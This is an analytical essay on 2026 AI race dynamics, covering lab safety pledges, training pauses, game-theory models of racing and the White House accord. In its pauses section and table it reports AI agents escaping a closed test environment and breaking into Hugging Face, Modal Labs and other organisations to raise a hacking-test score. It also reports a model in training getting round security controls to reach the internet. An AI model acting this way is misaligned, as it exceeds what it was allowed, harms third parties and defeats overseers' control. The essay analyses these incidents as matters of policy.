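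In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In January 2026, Amodei expected AGI within a year or two, which would meet that timing condition. OpenAI has kept competing, and it can do so without breaking its promise because the charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival is close enough and careful enough.

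### A promise that came due

Anthropic's founders had distrusted a company's promises, and they tried to make their own more specific. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped this pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

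This is a mild case of the commitment problem. The promise was easy to keep in 2023, when dangerous capabilities seemed some way off, but it became harder as those capabilities got closer and competition grew. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the original terms.

The new rule resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team can be only as careful as its lead allows. The rule gives the least protection when the race is closest. If every developer adopted it, only the leader would pause, and if the leading companies were level, none would. Each company would also have to judge its own lead, and could easily underestimate it when a pause was inconvenient.

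A month before the change, Amodei and Hassabis said at Davos that they would like more time, and Hassabis favoured a pause if everyone joined it. The new policy is consistent with those remarks, since neither man had offered to stop unilaterally. In the following months, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work unilaterally.

### The pauses of 2026

The first pause in training followed a security failure. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a hacking test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the incident the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

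OpenAI gave details of that pause in *Path to Astra*, a September post, and Anthropic described a smaller one in an August post on alignment and security. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covers OpenAI's second pause and a later delay at Anthropic. Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, or pre-training, the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

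| | What stopped | For how long | What came before it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July–August** | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| **Anthropic, August** | External hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests | The launch of Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September |
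| **OpenAI, September** | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | A model in training got round security controls and reached the internet | Work on less capable models |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pre-training of its next leading model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident, according to Amodei | Smaller-scale research |

After its second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. By late November it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The second pause therefore delayed OpenAI's products by weeks or a couple of months. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, while OpenAI said in its own report that the internet breach triggered it.

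Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the US government had already forced both companies to delay models that year.

For a few weeks in August, the leading AI companies seemed to be slowing down together. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Racing drivers can also count on officials to punish anyone who overtakes, while nobody could punish an AI company for speeding up. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models within about two weeks of his article.

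*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and the others pause related work too. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper sets out four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement. In 2026 the companies mostly paused after their own failures but not after one another's, although Amodei argued in September that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

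### Why a company would stop alone

These pauses can happen even if companies are usually in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company never gains by pausing alone, because a breach can change a company's payoffs for a while. In the first table, racing is worth 1 more than pacing whatever the rival does. Suppose that after a breach, racing would lower the company's payoff by 1.5, through lawsuits, lost customers and further damage, until it fixed the fault. Racing would then be worth 2.5 instead of 4 if the rival paced, and 0.5 instead of 2 if the rival raced. Pacing would still be worth 3 and 1, so the company would pause until it had fixed the fault and then race again.

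A company in this position would stop the activity that had gone wrong and restart it when its own safeguards were ready, whether or not its rivals had stopped. Both of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's in August fit this pattern. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had acted without knowing what standards its rivals kept. A player in a stag hunt would want to know that before holding back, but OpenAI apparently had enough reason to pause without knowing it.

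Liability and reputation work best against accidents with a clear victim and culprit. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and could find out who. A company that caused a catastrophe might not survive to pay for it, and could not pay more than it owned however great the damage. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but not sufficient, and Amodei agrees that the law needs safety rules as well. The pauses after the break-ins are therefore poor evidence of what a company would do if it were close to winning the race and the danger were larger but less certain.

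Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain as damage control, since no incident came before it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal weaknesses and was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. It said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

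These measures are consistent with a sincere fear of disaster, but they also protect Anthropic's most valuable property. The company had just raised $81.3 billion in a share sale on 19 November, so it could afford the delay better than most. It announced the delay in an essay in which it also asked Congress for new laws. Lotz describes Anthropic as at the front of the field, and Roussel and colleagues found that a leader may be able to pause and still expect to win.

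Because a company can have so many motives for pausing, a pause is weak evidence of which game it is in. Suppose an observer initially thinks a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma are equally likely. If a company would pause after a serious breach 80% of the time in a stag hunt and 70% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, because of the harm to the company itself, then seeing it pause raises the probability of a stag hunt only from 50% to 53%. A delay without a breach could be better evidence. If a company would delay 30% of the time in a stag hunt and 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, the observer would end up at 75%. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also delay to impress lawmakers or customers, which could easily raise the 10% to 25% and leave the observer at 55%.

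Statements don't solve this problem either, and nobody has yet been able to see what a company would do once all its serious rivals had stopped.

People within a company may not share one set of payoffs. Lotz cites Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, an idea Amodei has rejected. If different people took charge, the company's payoffs might change, even with the same rivals and technology.

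### Petition, plan, accord and dialogue

The pauses did not change the rules of the race. Four initiatives between July and November tried to change them, which in the models they could do through monitoring, enforcement or payoffs.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter came first, on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter didn't call for a pause. Axios reports that OpenAI helped write the letter and endorsed it, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

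The letter didn't change anyone's payoffs or commit its signatories to anything. It might help a little if the race is a stag hunt, because employees of rival companies could see how many of their counterparts wanted the same thing. Those employees can't stop their companies from racing, but a developer that ignored them might find it harder to keep its staff.

Amodei's September plan would do more for monitoring. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes evaluators who could enter a company's offices, use its systems, read its internal risk assessments and publish what they found, subject to limited security and confidentiality restrictions. If rivals can read those findings, they would detect cheating sooner. Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, though the arrangement was voluntary and the company could end it.

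His November proposals would add enforcement. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards were inadequate. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a trial version, in which it waits 14 days before doing research into greater capabilities with a model that advances the field.

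The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose each model takes 120 days to build, and work can't start until the previous model is available to help. A 14-day wait would make each generation take 12% longer, and a 90-day wait 75% longer. In practice both effects would be smaller, since researchers could use the older model in the meantime.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Amodei's November essay within hours. They proposed a ceiling on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which they would adjust over time. A speed limit delays the prize, but a ceiling would also make it smaller, and in most of the models rivals race less hard for a smaller prize. This would work only if developers expected the ceiling to hold. If they expected to renegotiate it in a few years, reaching it first would still be valuable.

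Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A common measure of progress would make an agreed pace easier to define. However, perplexity could miss skills that a model gains after pre-training, and a company could cheat by reporting an old model. Publishing the figures could also show two close rivals how small the gap between them is.

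The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, has four layers of oversight, but its effect on the race is limited because it does little to help competitors verify each other's restraint. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company works with its own outside evaluator, who reports to a committee of that company's board. This might catch a fault that managers had missed, but rivals learn nothing unless the company publishes the report.

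Enforcement is even weaker. Crowell &amp; Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary self-policing. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. The text allows for the measures to become law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

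Competitive pressure is a reason to doubt voluntary schemes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts two precedents. Scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 did much to keep research on recombinant DNA from running ahead of safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. AI companies are closer to Boeing's position because they compete for customers and investors as well as scientific credit.

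The last initiative is the dialogue between the United States and China, announced after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned another exchange by November. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It wouldn't show either side how fast the other was developing AI, so it would offer little of the verification a joint slowdown would need. It may still have some value as a first step, because each side can learn whether the other reports honestly when the stakes are low.

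### The cartel charge

When rival companies agree to hold back, economists first suspect that they want higher profits. According to *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, an editorial in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, David Sacks said that the leading AI companies were pretending to need a suspension of competition law so that they could form a cartel. In his September plan, Amodei does say that governments may have to give companies limited exemptions from competition law so that they can cooperate on safety.

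Some of Anthropic's positions would suit a company that wanted to weaken its competitors. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic did not sign a July statement supporting open-weight models. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a model on answers from someone else's model. Anthropic said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. A crackdown could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it would also protect Anthropic's sales.

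Amodei's other positions fit the charge less well. He wants a federal law to set a minimum standard, with the states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability. A company that wanted shelter would probably ask for one weak federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. He also asks for limits on training the most advanced models, and his own company would reach those limits before most of its competitors.

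A rule can help incumbents even if they propose it in good faith, since they could reach a threshold before the rule took effect. Lawmakers could address this without determining Anthropic's motives. They could exclude discussions of prices and customers from any antitrust exemption, have a competition authority attend the companies' meetings, and apply the rules only to models near the frontier.

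Nvidia and Meta also opposed a slowdown. The World Journal attributes their objections to self-interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta has struggled to reach the top three. A company in second or third place has the same reason to object as a state in that position. The newspaper adds that share prices fell sharply after the calls for a slower pace, when AI spending was expected to reach up to 2.5% of US output the following year.

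### Why governments object to slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would hand America's lead to China. Chinese officials called the idea a stalling tactic by American AI companies, according to the World Journal.

The American objection has some force. If every American developer stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers carried on at the same speed, the Americans would lose nearly half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best Chinese open-weight model. A lead of several months does leave room for some delay, and Chinese developers who learn from American models might slow down too. But neither point would support a long pause that China didn't join.

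China's objection also makes sense given Amodei's proposal that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. To Beijing, this looks like a request to slow down and stay behind. In Roussel and colleagues' example, a state well behind pauses only when the harm from disaster is more than twice the level at which the leader pauses. A plan that offered China a share of the benefits would have a better chance, but it would give up part of the lead Washington wants to keep.

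Both governments have shown some concern about the danger. In July, Xi warned of losing control of AI and called for monitoring and international rules. In September, the lawmakers behind three US state AI safety laws wrote to the leading companies that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They were asking for cooperation that might need permission from a federal government opposed to slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

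### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race exists. Such talk can help start one by leading developers to cut corners and governments to see one another as enemies. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead.

Their argument is strongest if the contest is a stag hunt. The "missile gap" shows how a false belief about a rival can spread. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

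Race talk was common in 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an essay in which Amodei pictured armies of autonomous drones and an alliance of democracies using export controls and supply chains to shut out autocracies. The Super Intelligence Force is meant to keep America leading the world. Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The name of a game changed how Stanford students played it, so an official term that suggests an enormous prize may do harm.

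It is much harder to show that the rhetoric caused the race. Companies had strong commercial reasons to compete before their leaders began to talk like Cold War strategists, and people in a race tend to call it one. Even the *Pacing the Frontier* letter stressed competitive pressure, as a reason to cooperate. In a stag hunt, too, softer language would help only if companies and governments could also check that their rivals meant it.

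### What the public wants

Most of the people who would bear the risk take no part in these negotiations, and surveys are one of the few sources of evidence about what they want. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll later that year, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it was proven safe, and 5% supported the existing approach.

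The second result needs some caution, because the institute campaigns for a ban and few people would object to the word "safe". Gallup's question is better, since respondents had to choose between safety and speed. But Gallup didn't ask what they would give up, such as an earlier cure for a disease, or whether they would still favor slowing down if China didn't. Both surveys also came before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

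People agreed much less about who should be in charge. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. People who want slower AI development may therefore oppose giving companies or the government the power to impose it.

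Pew also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. A single American or Chinese holder would start without the trust of most people in most of these countries. The European Union was the most trusted, but all six companies that signed the White House accord are American.
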